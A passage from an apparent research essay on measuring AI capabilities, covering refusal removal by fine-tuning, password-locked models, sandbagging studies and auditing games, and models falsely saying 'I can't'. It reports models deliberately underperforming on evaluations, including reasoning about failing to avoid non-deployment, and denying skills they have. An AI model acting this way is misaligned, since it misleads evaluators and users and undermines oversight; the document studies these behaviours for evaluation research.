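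- Someone can get the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning it on much less data than pretraining used, by altering its internals directly, or by some other technique that draws on latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities".
- The model is capable of some other task that it could do only by doing this one.

When a prompt contained subtle bugs, OpenAI's Codex tended to write buggier code than it did after a clean prompt, and the gap was wider in larger models. Because Codex was capable of better code, OpenAI treated the extra bugs as a sign that the model was misaligned with what the user wanted rather than lacking in skill.

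These conditions are reasonable as a definition but harder to use as a test. To apply the first one, an evaluator must already know whether a technique draws on an old capability or adds a new one, which is the question she is trying to answer. The comparison with pretraining is also too generous. Suppose a model learned from 10 trillion tokens in pretraining and is then trained on a hundred textbooks of 200,000 tokens each. The textbooks add only 0.0002% to its training data, but they could teach it a great deal. A better comparison is with the amount of training a similar model would need to learn the skill from scratch.

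The condition about other tasks has the advantage that evaluators can test it without retraining the model. For example, a model that refuses to look for security flaws may still agree to repair a program, and if it repairs the flaw correctly, it has probably found it. But the evaluator has to be sure that the model couldn't have made the repair without finding the flaw. It might have replaced an old piece of code with a standard safe version without identifying what was wrong with it.

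### Where does "little" end?

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to separate the two without comparing amounts of data. They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget. Training elicits a capability if it only makes behaviours in this set more or less likely, and creates one if it adds new behaviours to the set.

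They start from a standard result about training that rewards good responses and penalises departures from the original model. Ideally, it leads to

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where p₀ is the original model's probability of giving response y to request x, q is its probability after training, R is the reward and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. Z only makes the probabilities add up to one.

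The formula multiplies each response's old probability, so a response with zero probability stays at zero, but a rare response can become common. The model that attempts one harmful request in a million can be treated as having two responses, attempting and refusing. For attempts to become as common as refusals, their reward must be higher by β × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. Training could make this change without giving the model any answer it couldn't have given before.

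Almost any text has a probability above zero, so nearly all training would count as elicitation under the formula alone. UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks tokens at random, has one chance in 10^500 of writing a flawless chemistry answer. The reward needed to make that answer as likely as all other answers combined is about 1,151β, only 83 times as much as in the previous case. But this kind of training can reward only answers the model produces, and UNIFORM would have to write about 10^500 answers before the right one was likely to appear. Li and Liu therefore count only what a model can produce within a realistic budget.

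They accept that the boundary depends on the model, the sampling method, the grading method and the available computing power. A laboratory that draws ten million samples may find an answer that a hobbyist who draws a hundred would never see. They therefore argue that there is no single answer to whether the original model could do the task until someone specifies a computing budget.

Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information the model takes in during training. Before the model learns from each example, they record how much the correct answer surprises it, in bits. They then subtract the average surprise that remains on new examples when training is over:

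absorbed information = Σ (surprise at example i − final surprise on new examples).

Suppose two models both finish with an average surprise of 0.5 bits per example. The first model's surprise is 6 bits at the first example, 1 bit at the second and 0.5 bits from then on, so it has absorbed 5.5 + 0.5 = 6 bits. The second model averages 3.5 bits over 500 examples before it reaches the same level, so it has absorbed 500 × 3 = 1,500 bits. The models perform equally well at the end, but the first is much more likely to have had the skill already.

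Donoway and colleagues use simplified models of learning to explain how this can happen. If a learner already has a few possible ways of doing a task, one example may be enough to pick out the right one. Someone who asks "What is 2 + 2?" might want "4" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example shows which. If a task requires 100 separate concepts and each example teaches one at random, a learner needs about 519 examples on average to learn them all. Donoway and colleagues offer these simplified models as illustrations, not as descriptions of real neural networks. The amount of information a learner absorbs also depends on the training method.

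Researchers warn that models often learn the format of an answer quickly and its content slowly. Similarly, a refusing model's score could rise quickly at first as the model stops refusing, then slowly as it learns the subject. An evaluator who looked only at the total amount of training would miss this, so it is worth recording the score at several points during training.

A model that succeeds after very little retraining may still have been unable to do the task before, if it lacked only a small piece of knowledge. Suppose it knew every step of a procedure except one temperature. It couldn't carry out the procedure, but a single training example could supply the number. Success after little retraining is therefore stronger evidence of prior ability for broad skills than for single facts. It is also stronger evidence when the evaluator asks questions that the retraining material doesn't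 answer.

### Skills hidden behind a password

One way to check the cost test is to try it on models known to have the skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, and to answer like a much weaker model otherwise. The models still did well with the password, which showed that they had the skills. The researchers then tried to bring the skills back without the password.

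The main experiments used models with about seven billion weights, which is small by today's standards. The hidden skills were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and explaining what was wrong with code. On tasks with long answers, one good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Restoring it on the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a program.

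Training on examples from one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. This is better evidence that the model already had the ability than the small amount of training alone, because an example from one subject is very unlikely to have taught the model another. An evaluator could similarly retrain a refusing model on material that contains nothing about the subject of the test.

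In another experiment, the models were retrained on examples from a weaker model that made many mistakes. They ended up better than the weaker model, so they weren't simply copying it, but they often performed far worse than they did with the password. An evaluator who had only poor examples would have seen a real improvement and still underestimated what the model could do.

Retraining failed in other ways too:

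- On the explanations of faulty code, even good examples left a large gap, probably because the models couldn't imitate them well.
- When the researchers only marked answers right or wrong and gave no examples, success depended on how good the visible performance was to begin with. On mathematics, a model that was imitating a very weak one rarely found a correct answer, so there was little to reward.
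- Some tiny models had learned to hide the skill from the start of their training. They needed two to four times as much data as models that had learned to hide it later, although the amounts were still small.

If retraining doesn't bring out a skill, the model may still have it, because the examples may have been poor or the reward too rare. Evaluators are most at risk of missing a skill when the model is better than any human at the task, because nobody can write good examples of it.

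The successes show that a little training is often enough to bring out a skill that a model already has, but not how often the same training would teach the skill to a model that lacks it. An evaluator needs both figures to interpret a success. Real refusing models may also differ from these models, because Greenblatt and colleagues specially trained the hidden skills, which may have made them easier to bring out. They also note that when fine-tuning undid safety training in earlier studies, it wasn't always clear whether it had brought out a hidden capability or taught the model the capability again.

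### Removing the refusals from gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss for anyone to download. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues investigated how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). One extra stage of training cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% while largely preserving its scores on general tests. In separate runs, the researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in cybersecurity.

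Scores in biology rose a lot. On a set of long written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while human experts scored about 20%. By the end of the biology training, the model scored higher than the experts. It still scored below them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though some of the training targeted that skill.

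Wallace and colleagues attribute the biology gains partly to the loss of refusals and partly to greater skill. The biology run included training against refusals, so separating the two effects requires comparing its results with those of another copy they tested, which had only lost its refusals. Elsewhere they attribute most of the improvement to the loss of refusals and the use of the browser. That leaves a smaller share for new biological knowledge in the weights, since a browser lets a model look up what it doesn't know.

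The cybersecurity results were very different. The original model had never refused in these tests, so there was no unwillingness to remove. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking exercises like those in student competitions. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain. Without hints, every version of the model failed every time in five simulated computer networks. Three other ways of improving performance added at most four percentage points.

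In the earlier product, P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt), removing the refusals raised the first factor and left the second roughly unchanged. The cybersecurity training could raise only the second factor, and it barely did. This suggests that further training doesn't automatically create large new skills, even when experts do it. But this is only one case, and there were particular reasons for the poor result. The model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, and most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. The exercises also included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

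The biology gains would not pass the cost test on their own, because Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could afford much more than a little extra training. They gave a computing budget of seven figures in US dollars as an example. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours, or almost a quarter of that.

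OpenAI wanted to know what an attacker could end up with, so it didn't need to work out which skills the model had before retraining. It concluded that even the retrained model fell short of its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known threats. That is the right thing to measure when deciding whether to release weights, but it is a poor guide to what the original model could do, because the retraining deliberately adds whatever an attacker could teach.

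Anthropic's tests of helpful-only versions of its 2026 models avoid part of the problem. These versions had no refusals to remove, so removing refusals can't have taught them the skill. If one succeeds, it learned the skill in the training it shares with the finished version. The later safety training could still have removed the skill from the finished version, though the password experiments suggest that a skill can easily survive training that hides it.

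*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists helpful-only testing and small changes to a model's weights among the ways to avoid underestimating risk. It cautions that the worst behaviour found in a test is usually only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and that established methods can't yet give an upper bound with high confidence.

### A control that never learned the subject

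To find out how much a model learned from the retraining that removed its safety training, an evaluator can give the same retraining to a model that never learned the subject. Suppose a model that used to refuse questions about a dangerous branch of chemistry scores 62 out of 100 on them after retraining. The evaluator then gives the same retraining and questions to a control model of the same size and design, whose developer kept that branch out of its pretraining data.

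In one version of the experiment, the control scores 12 and the refusing model scores 62. The retraining apparently added about 12 points to the control, which started with no ability to do the task, so it is unlikely to explain the refusing model's score. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 50-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. Most of the refusing model's score must come from something it had before the retraining.

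In another version, the control scores 58. The difference is now 4 points, give or take about 14, so there may be no real difference. The retraining was enough to teach most of the skill to a model that lacked it, so the refusing model's success after retraining doesn't show whether it had the skill before. Similarly, if a woman can swim after a month of lessons that teach nearly everyone to swim, we can't tell whether she could swim before.

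A simple calculation shows how much each result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the refusing model had the skill and that it didn't. She thinks a model with the skill would have a 60% chance of scoring 60 or more after the retraining. If the control scored 12, she might put the chance for a model without the skill at 1%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the refusing model had the skill is then

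0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 98%.

If the control scored 58, she might put the chance of a model without the skill getting this result at 40%, and the probability that the model could already do the task would rise only from 50% to 60%.

| Control's score | Difference (95% margin) | Probability that the original had the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 points (39 to 61) | 50% before, 98% after |
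| 58 | 4 points (−10 to 18) | 50% before, 60% after |

The evaluator should also check how often the control attempts the questions. If the control still refuses 80 of them and gets 12 of the other 20 right, it succeeds in 60% of its attempts. This result resembles the version of the experiment in which the control scored 58, but it is based on only 20 answers.

Retraining also adds random variation to the results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary, harmless questions and answers, then gave them 440 unsafe requests. Even this training made the models comply much more often. The researchers repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. These figures measure willingness,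 and scores for skill might vary more or less. But a gap of 4 points between one retrained model and one control is too small to interpret, so the evaluator should retrain several copies of each.

A good control is expensive because it requires pretraining a second model on data that leaves out the subject. A developer could do this with smaller models and assume that the result carries over to larger ones, but larger models may learn more from the same examples. The control would then underestimate how much the retraining could teach a larger model.

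Even if the control scores 12, the refusing model may have known only the ordinary chemistry on which the dangerous branch builds. If the control's developer removed both kinds of knowledge, the refusing model could have learned the dangerous part quickly while the control lacked the background to do so. To rule this out, the evaluator needs a second control that knows the ordinary chemistry but has never seen the dangerous part. If the second control also scores 12, the refusing model almost certainly had the dangerous knowledge already. If it scores 60, the refusing model may have needed only a little more training to gain the skill, and a thief with the right teaching material could make either model dangerous with about the same effort.

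## Is a model that fails on purpose able to do the task?

When a model openly refuses a task, an evaluator knows to retrain it and check whether it can do the task. She gets no such warning from a model that sandbags, because it answers every question and its wrong answers look like honest mistakes.

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. The paper points out that both developers and AI systems may have reasons to make a test understate what a system can do. A high score on a dangerous task could bring extra safeguards or delay a release.

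Deliberate errors can mislead an evaluator more than refusals do. An evaluator can't tell from 100 refusals how often a model would succeed if it tried. But if the evaluator mistakes 100 deliberate errors for honest attempts and applies the method described earlier, they will conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 3%, even though the hypothetical sandbagging model would get 80% right if it tried.

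### Scoring worse than a guesser

In Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, Socrates asks who is better at giving false answers about arithmetic, someone who knows the subject or someone who doesn't. An ignorant person who wanted to lie about three times seven hundred might tell the truth by accident, whereas an expert could give a wrong answer every time.

Psychologists use the same idea to catch people who fake memory loss and other impairments. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that these tests usually offer two options per question, so someone who really can't answer should get about half right. Someone who gets far fewer right must have some idea of the correct answers and be avoiding them. Few fakers score that low, so clinicians combine several tests.

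Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 questions with four options each. A blind guesser would get 25 right on average, but the model gets 5. The chance of a guesser doing that badly is about one in 8.5 million, so the model's answers must depend somehow on which option is correct. Say that it knows a share k of the answers, avoids the correct option whenever it knows it, and guesses blindly the rest of the time. If s is the share of questions it gets right,

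s = (1 − k)/4, so k = 1 − 4s.

Here s is 5%, so k is 80%. If the model tried, it would get those 80 right and about 5 of the other 20 by luck, for a total of about 85.

Real models have done something very similar. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer four-option questions at a given percentage of their ability. Both got only 1.2% right when Claude was asked for 20% and Gemini for 30%. By the same calculation, a model with that score should get 96.4% right when it tries. Without the request, Claude had scored 96.8% and Gemini 97.6%.

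The calculation works well for these two because they knew nearly all the answers. It assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, but a model can be sure of getting a question wrong if it recognises just one wrong option. A model that could rule out one option in 80 of the 100 questions and knew nothing about the other 20 could also score 5. If it tried to answer correctly, it would have to guess among three options in those 80 questions, and would get only about 32 right overall. A score of 5 could therefore come from a model with an honest score anywhere from 32 to 85.

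A score well below chance is good evidence that a model knows something about the answers, but it can make the model seem to know much more than it does. Cacioli asked a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to pick the least likely of ten options, and in physics it picked the correct answer only 3.0% of the time. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, it should have scored 73% when trying to answer correctly, but it scored 33.8%.

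The evaluator also has to work out what counts as chance. Gan and colleagues note that a model can score below one in four without knowing anything if the correct answers are unevenly spread. If D were correct in only 15 of the 100 questions, a model that always answered D would score 15 without reading them. To show that the model knows the answers, its score has to be clearly lower than it would be if the model always chose the letter that is least often correct.

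### Why a low score usually proves less

A model that knows all the answers but picks options at random will score about 25 out of 100, just like a model that knows none of them. Gan and colleagues therefore treat a score below chance as strong evidence that a model knows the answers, but they conclude nothing from the absence of such a score.

Cacioli told three small models to underperform and expected them to score below chance, but none did. He tested them in four subjects, with 500 ten-option questions in each. Chance was 10%, and the lowest score in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third changed many of its answers, but mostly to options in the middle of the list, regardless of where the correct answer was. Its score rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose correct answer was in one of those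 positions.

When Cacioli instead asked for the least likely answer, the two models that had not followed his instruction to underperform usually scored well below chance. They had the knowledge to avoid correct answers but hadn't used it under the earlier instruction. The results for Claude and Gemini suggest that this failure was a limitation of small models.

Deliberate failure is even harder to detect on questions without answer options. If a model has to describe a software flaw in its own words, a guess will almost never be right, so no score can be noticeably worse than guessing. A model that knows the flaw might answer that the program "may not handle all inputs safely", which is too vague to earn a point, but a model that doesn't know the flaw might write the same sentence.

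Even a score far below chance doesn't show why the model avoided the correct answers. It might have misread the instructions and looked for the false statement in each list instead of the true one. In that case, the score would still be evidence that the model knows the answers, but the model wouldn't be sandbagging.

### Trying to do something else

Austin's golfer tried to hole a short putt and missed. Another golfer might miss the same putt on purpose to let his boss win. The two misses could look identical, but only the first is a problem for the conditional analysis. The second golfer would have holed the putt if he had tried, so the analysis correctly implies that he could.

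It gives the right answer about the sandbagging model for the same reason. The model would get 80 questions right if it tried to answer them correctly. Unlike a refusing model, it is actively trying to fail. The evaluator mistakes its answers for attempts at the task. If they were, she would be right to conclude that a model that tries 100 times and always fails is probably unable to do it.

Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test of trying would prevent this mistake only in some cases. A model that picks options at random fails the test because its answers don't vary systematically with the question, so the evaluator would discard them and draw no conclusion. But the model in the earlier example that answered 58 for 23 + 34 passed the test. It was counted as having tried to add and got the sum wrong, though it might have worked out the correct sum and added one on purpose.

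If the model's answers are always exactly one too high, it must be finding the right sum first and then changing it. Less regular errors could come from either deliberate failure or poor arithmetic. An evaluator could try to tell which by putting the same sums into an everyday task, such as adding up a shopping bill. Correct totals there would show that the model can add, and would make its errors on the exam look suspicious. She would learn much less from wrong totals, because the model might be failing on purpose in both places.

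### Can evaluators catch it?

The early experiments aimed to show that sandbagging was possible. Van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then among the leading models, to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities but well on tests of harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless given a password. The models also hid these abilities on published tests not used in the training, including WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

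Van der Weij and colleagues also got models to aim for a particular score. The newer models that Gan and colleagues tested were bad at this when guided only by a prompt. Claude Opus 5 got 98.0% right when asked to perform at 60% of its ability, and 22.4% right when asked to perform at 40%.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams, run by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and two partner organisations. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on some tests. The other team had to identify those two, and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three models that had not been trained to underperform and cleared Cedar,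 which was sandbagging on many of the tests.

In the next round the testers could also train the models. They trained them repeatedly on one worked solution to a test question, written by a stronger model. This recovered all of Cedar's hidden performance and changed the testers' minds about Cedar, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly.

| Model | What it was doing | Testers' confidence that it was sandbagging, before training | After training |
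|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Answering honestly | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Answering honestly | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Answering honestly | 95% | 95% |

To win, the testers had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that each honest one was. Taylor and colleagues think the testers probably exaggerated their confidence to meet these thresholds.

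The main problem with training as a test was that it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, so the testers kept suspecting it. A small model that they knew to be honest gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. The game's rules counted a model as sandbagging if it was hiding as little as 10 points, so a gain of that size could come from either an honest model or a sandbagging one. On noughts and crosses, training raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the moves in the example.

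Training can also exaggerate how much a model was hiding. Oak was hiding 13 points on the hacking exercises. The testers ran out of time to train it on them, but when the researchers did so after the game, its score rose by 35 points. The other 22 points must have come from ordinary improvement, whether the example taught Oak something new or only helped it use what it knew better. An evaluator who saw only the 35-point rise would have correctly concluded that Oak was sandbagging, but would have greatly overestimated how much.

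Whether a model seems to be sandbagging depends heavily on what testers expect of it. Yew was a copy of the small model that testers were using as an honest comparison, altered only to look larger. The testers expected better results from a larger model, so Yew's ordinary weaknesses looked suspicious. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is defined relative to a model's capability, which may be unknown.

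Asking the model doesn't help much either. In one experiment, *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly answered yes to three and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to six, although three other models got all 11 right.

Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. This training had recovered hidden abilities in some earlier studies, but it recovered none here. That is a good reason not to assume a helpful-only model is doing its best.

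They advise developers to remove any sandbagging by training on examples of the task, without first trying to prove that it is there. Like OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, this can show how dangerous a model could become, but not what it could do before the training. The results also come from only one team of testers and ten models, five of them from a practice round. As with the password experiments, sandbagging that researchers trained into a model may be unusually easy to remove.

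### Did somebody tell the model to fail?

In nearly all of these experiments, someone had told or trained the model to underperform. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that such results reveal little about what models would do without such instructions or training. They compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those attempts seemed to be working until the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

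One criticism of van der Weij and colleagues' experiment is that it lacked the right control. The researchers told a model to answer questions about hazardous topics either incorrectly or correctly, and it gave more wrong answers when told to answer incorrectly. We would see the same result if models tend to follow instructions, which is much less alarming.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the experiment as evidence that models want to hide their abilities. The criticism matters less if the worry is about what developers might do. A company that wanted a lenient safety assessment could instruct its own model to underperform, and an obedient model would comply. In reply to a similar point, Summerfield and colleagues argue that a fully compliant model is less of a risk because people can tell it what to do. That does little to reassure an outside evaluator who doesn't know what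 the company has told the model.

Other experiments come closer to unprompted sandbagging. Summerfield and colleagues describe one by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. The researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. They did not tell it to fail, but it scored lower than it did without the warning and mentioned the need to underperform in its written reasoning.

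Summerfield and colleagues suspect that many experiments of this kind show only how models handle conflicting instructions. If someone told a model to recommend one dessert and also told it that another was better, it might waver between them, and nobody would find that sinister. This comparison seems to fit the mathematics test less well, because the model had to work out for itself that failing would serve its goal. But the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat to it, so the test doesn't show how often a model would sandbag when given neither.

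Jang, Falck and colleagues found in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that leading models sometimes reason about holding back during training if they have enough information about how the training works. The models did so more often when they came across this information in their surroundings than when the developer's instructions included it, which is some evidence that they were not merely obeying the developer. However, the researchers also found that current models are more capable of forming such plans than inclined to act on them.

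Scores can also fall a long way without any training to deceive. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports drops of up to 77 percentage points on school mathematics problems. But the researchers searched for prompts that would cause these drops, so the results show how much a model's performance can depend on context, not how often it falls on its own. The sandbagging test in *Propensities Please*, published in October 2026, still tells the model that it should underperform.

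None of these experiments measures how often models sandbag when nobody has given them a reason to. The policy institute IAPS is more confident in its report *Evaluation Awareness*, which cites Apollo Research as part of growing evidence that sandbagging already occurs. The disagreement is partly about what counts as sandbagging. There is good evidence that models underperform in response to a goal and a warning in their prompt, but much weaker evidence that they do so for purposes of their own.

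Developers can check transcripts of their own tests for cases where a model fails on purpose without being prompted to. According to *Sandbagging*, a summary of Anthropic's checks on Claude Mythos Preview, the company had another model grade 1,000 transcripts for signs such as deliberate inaccuracy. More than half came from a helpful-only version working on biology. The helpful-only version of the later Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on biology tasks. That is closer to spontaneous sandbagging than anything in the experiments, although considering it is not the same as doing it. A transcript review could also miss a model like Cedar, because testers found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers.

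### When success is easy to check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that evaluators may be able to rule out sandbagging on many tasks without having to detect it. His "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, if a model can do a task and people can check whether the task was done, they can use existing training methods to get the model to do it. He limits this to models that are not wildly superhuman, and he is unsure whether it is true.

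In his example, a computer shows a blue banana on its screen only if someone has hacked it. The evaluators don't know how to hack it, but they can easily see whether the banana is there. If a model can hack the computer but is holding back, they can reward it whenever the banana appears. Each reward adjusts the weights to make success more likely, regardless of what the model was trying to do. If the hypothesis is true and the banana still doesn't appear after thorough training, the model probably can't hack the computer.

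As in the password experiments, evaluators have nothing to reward if a model never succeeds during training. Carlsmith therefore also considers a weaker hypothesis, limited to tasks that people can already do. Evaluators can write out a solution to such a task and train the model on it, even if the model has never produced one itself.

A model that wanted to hold back might not know which tasks people can demonstrate. If it deliberately failed at one of these, people could train it on demonstrations and perhaps change the motives it was protecting. It might then decide that sandbagging wasn't worth the risk. Carlsmith notes that in this case the model's uncertainty, not the power of the training, would be preventing the sandbagging.

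The experiments so far support the weaker hypothesis better. Jang and colleagues trained models to hold back on biosecurity and AI research tasks, and these models resisted later reward-based training. Training on examples of good solutions quickly restored their skills. In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, one worked solution was enough. The resistant models show that rewarding success isn't always enough, but they don't refute the broader hypothesis, which allows any existing training method and some exceptions.

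That leaves out skills that no person can demonstrate, which may include some of the most dangerous ones. Many harmful tasks also fall outside both hypotheses because nobody can responsibly check the result. An evaluator can safely watch a test computer for a blue banana, but she can't ask someone to make a nerve agent to test the model's recipe.

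## Is it true when a refusing model says "I can't"?

A model that declines a request often says "I can't help with that", but this may not mean that it lacks the ability. People often say "I can't" when they mean "I won't", and at least one AI model has denied having a skill that it showed when asked about something more pleasant. This matters if an evaluator can't safely test whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent and asks it instead.

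### A cat but not a bomb

In 2025, Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* described tests of Claude 3 Sonnet on ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). The researchers asked the model whether it could draw various things. They told it to leave morality aside and said it didn't have to draw anything, because they only wanted to know whether it was "physically" able to. Claude said it could draw a cat, and drew one. When they asked about a bomb, it replied, "I do not actually have the capability to draw pictures".

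Claude also agreed to draw a mango, a person skiing and a cute puppy, but refused to draw death, tear gas and a demonic, half-starved zombie puppy. When it refused the zombie puppy, it said it couldn't make ASCII art at all. Its drawing of a cat shows that this was false, although a zombie puppy may be a little harder to draw than a cute one.

About three quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects split this way. The researchers chose which examples to publish, thought the wording of the question mattered, and made no strong claim about how often Claude models do this or why. Claude 3 Sonnet dates from 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which succeeded it that year, didn't deny being able to make ASCII art. The three-quarters figure is therefore weak evidence about current models.

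The direction of the splits is better evidence of a real pattern, because the researchers found no pair in which Claude said it could draw the unpleasant thing but not the pleasant one. Suppose nine pairs split. If the direction were random, the chance of all nine favouring the pleasant subject would be 1/2⁹, or one in 512.

They saw something similar when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, another 2024 model, to search GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Haiku had no internet access. It listed projects when asked about delicious fish and singing robins, but said it couldn't search GitHub directly when asked about rotten fish and fighting robins. Anthropic suggests that Haiku may have taken "search" to include recalling projects from memory only when the subject was pleasant. Haiku's "I can't" was true, and the lists were arguably more misleading than the refusals, since a user could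 easily have thought Haiku had searched the site.

### What "I can't help with that" could mean

"I can't" might be a claim about competence, which is false if the model has the skill. It might instead be a claim about what the model's rules or character permit, as when a pharmacist says "I can't do that", and this may be true even if the model has the skill. A model trained on thousands of refusals that begin "I'm sorry, but I can't" may also repeat those words as a set phrase, whether it is unable or unwilling.

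OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes sample replies that use "can't" for both inability and refusal. When a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, the approved reply is that the model can't quite make out the label. When a user asks for the full text of a children's story, the reply is that the model can't provide it, although the obstacle is a rule about respecting creators' rights. If the examples used in training have similar wording, users won't be able to tell from "can't" alone whether the model is unable or unwilling.

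An evaluator can learn more by changing the request and seeing whether the reply changes:

| If "I can't" is | The reply should change when |
|---|---|
| A claim about competence | The task becomes easier, or the model gets a tool that it needs |
| A claim about rules or character | The rules change or the purpose becomes harmless, even if the task is just as hard |
| A set phrase | The request sounds less like the ones that models learn to refuse, even if nothing else changes |

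The question set morality aside and Claude 3 Sonnet's answers mentioned capability, so its denials were not, at least on the surface, claims about rules. It seems more likely that Claude was repeating a set phrase, since its replies about a bomb, death and tear gas all began with the same 21-word sentence. When the researchers asked about drawing two friends, Claude said that it could generate ASCII art and then, a few sentences later, that it couldn't. That looks more like two stock descriptions of an AI assistant run together than a considered report on one skill. A set phrase can still mislead a user who believes it.

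### A lie, an error or neither?

Lying is, roughly, saying something you believe is false in order to deceive someone. Whether a false "I can't" is a lie therefore depends partly on what the model believes about its own abilities, if it has beliefs at all. A model can't read its own weights. Much of what it says about itself comes from its training text, which includes descriptions of older AI systems, and from examples that developers wrote. These descriptions can easily be out of date or too broad. For instance, a model trained on a sentence about being unable to create image files might deny that it can make pictures out of text.

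Models have some knowledge of their limits. Researchers have found that language models can estimate, to some extent, whether their answers are likely to be correct. Researchers have also given models questions that an accompanying text didn't answer, and found signs in the network's internal activity that the questions were unanswerable, even when the prompt didn't mention that possibility. A model's statement about an ability may therefore differ from what its network encodes about it.

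Knowing which tools it has is a separate problem for a model, because the same weights may have a web browser in one product and not in another. An Anthropic researcher tested an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer and had browsed Wikipedia in earlier sessions. In a new session, the researcher asked it to find photos of them online, and it replied that it couldn't access the internet. The researcher then asked what would happen if it clicked on Firefox, a web browser. It offered to show them, but clicked on the text editor next to the Firefox icon.

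The denial could have been an honest mistake, since a new session has no memory of earlier ones. The missed click is more suspicious, because in other sessions the model had hit the right icon every time or almost every time. But it was only one click, and even a model that rarely misses could have missed it by accident.

With the drawings, Anthropic suggests that the word "physically" may have left Claude unsure of its abilities, so that the subject of the drawing decided its answer. If so, the denial wasn't a lie, because Claude had no settled belief that it contradicted. An evaluator could test this by showing the model the cat it drew and asking about the bomb again. A model that had made an honest mistake should correct itself. A lie would be more plausible if the model kept denying the skill, but only when admitting to it would have unwelcome consequences. If its answer changed with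 every trivial rewording, the denial would probably be best described as neither a lie nor an honest mistake.

### Can a model learn to say that it can't?

In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) compares some refusals to learned helplessness, a condition in which people or animals stop trying to solve problems after repeated bad experiences they couldn't control. By this analogy, training gives low rewards to answers on a sensitive subject until the model stops attempting them and says it can't.

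Lee's evidence comes from long conversations with one unnamed commercial model. The model analysed the Korean market for AI hiring services in detail, but when Lee asked it to judge its own provider, it said it had no access to internal documents. This was a weak explanation, because the model presumably had no access to other companies' internal documents either.

The study doesn't establish much more than that. Lee held the conversations, classified the replies and pressed the model about its contradictions. The model eventually agreed that it was being inconsistent, but models under pressure often agree with the user. Some replies that Lee counts as refusals don't look like refusals. In one, the model agreed that the user would naturally feel pushed towards a paid service. In another, it denied, probably correctly, that the user had found a way to manipulate its inner workings.

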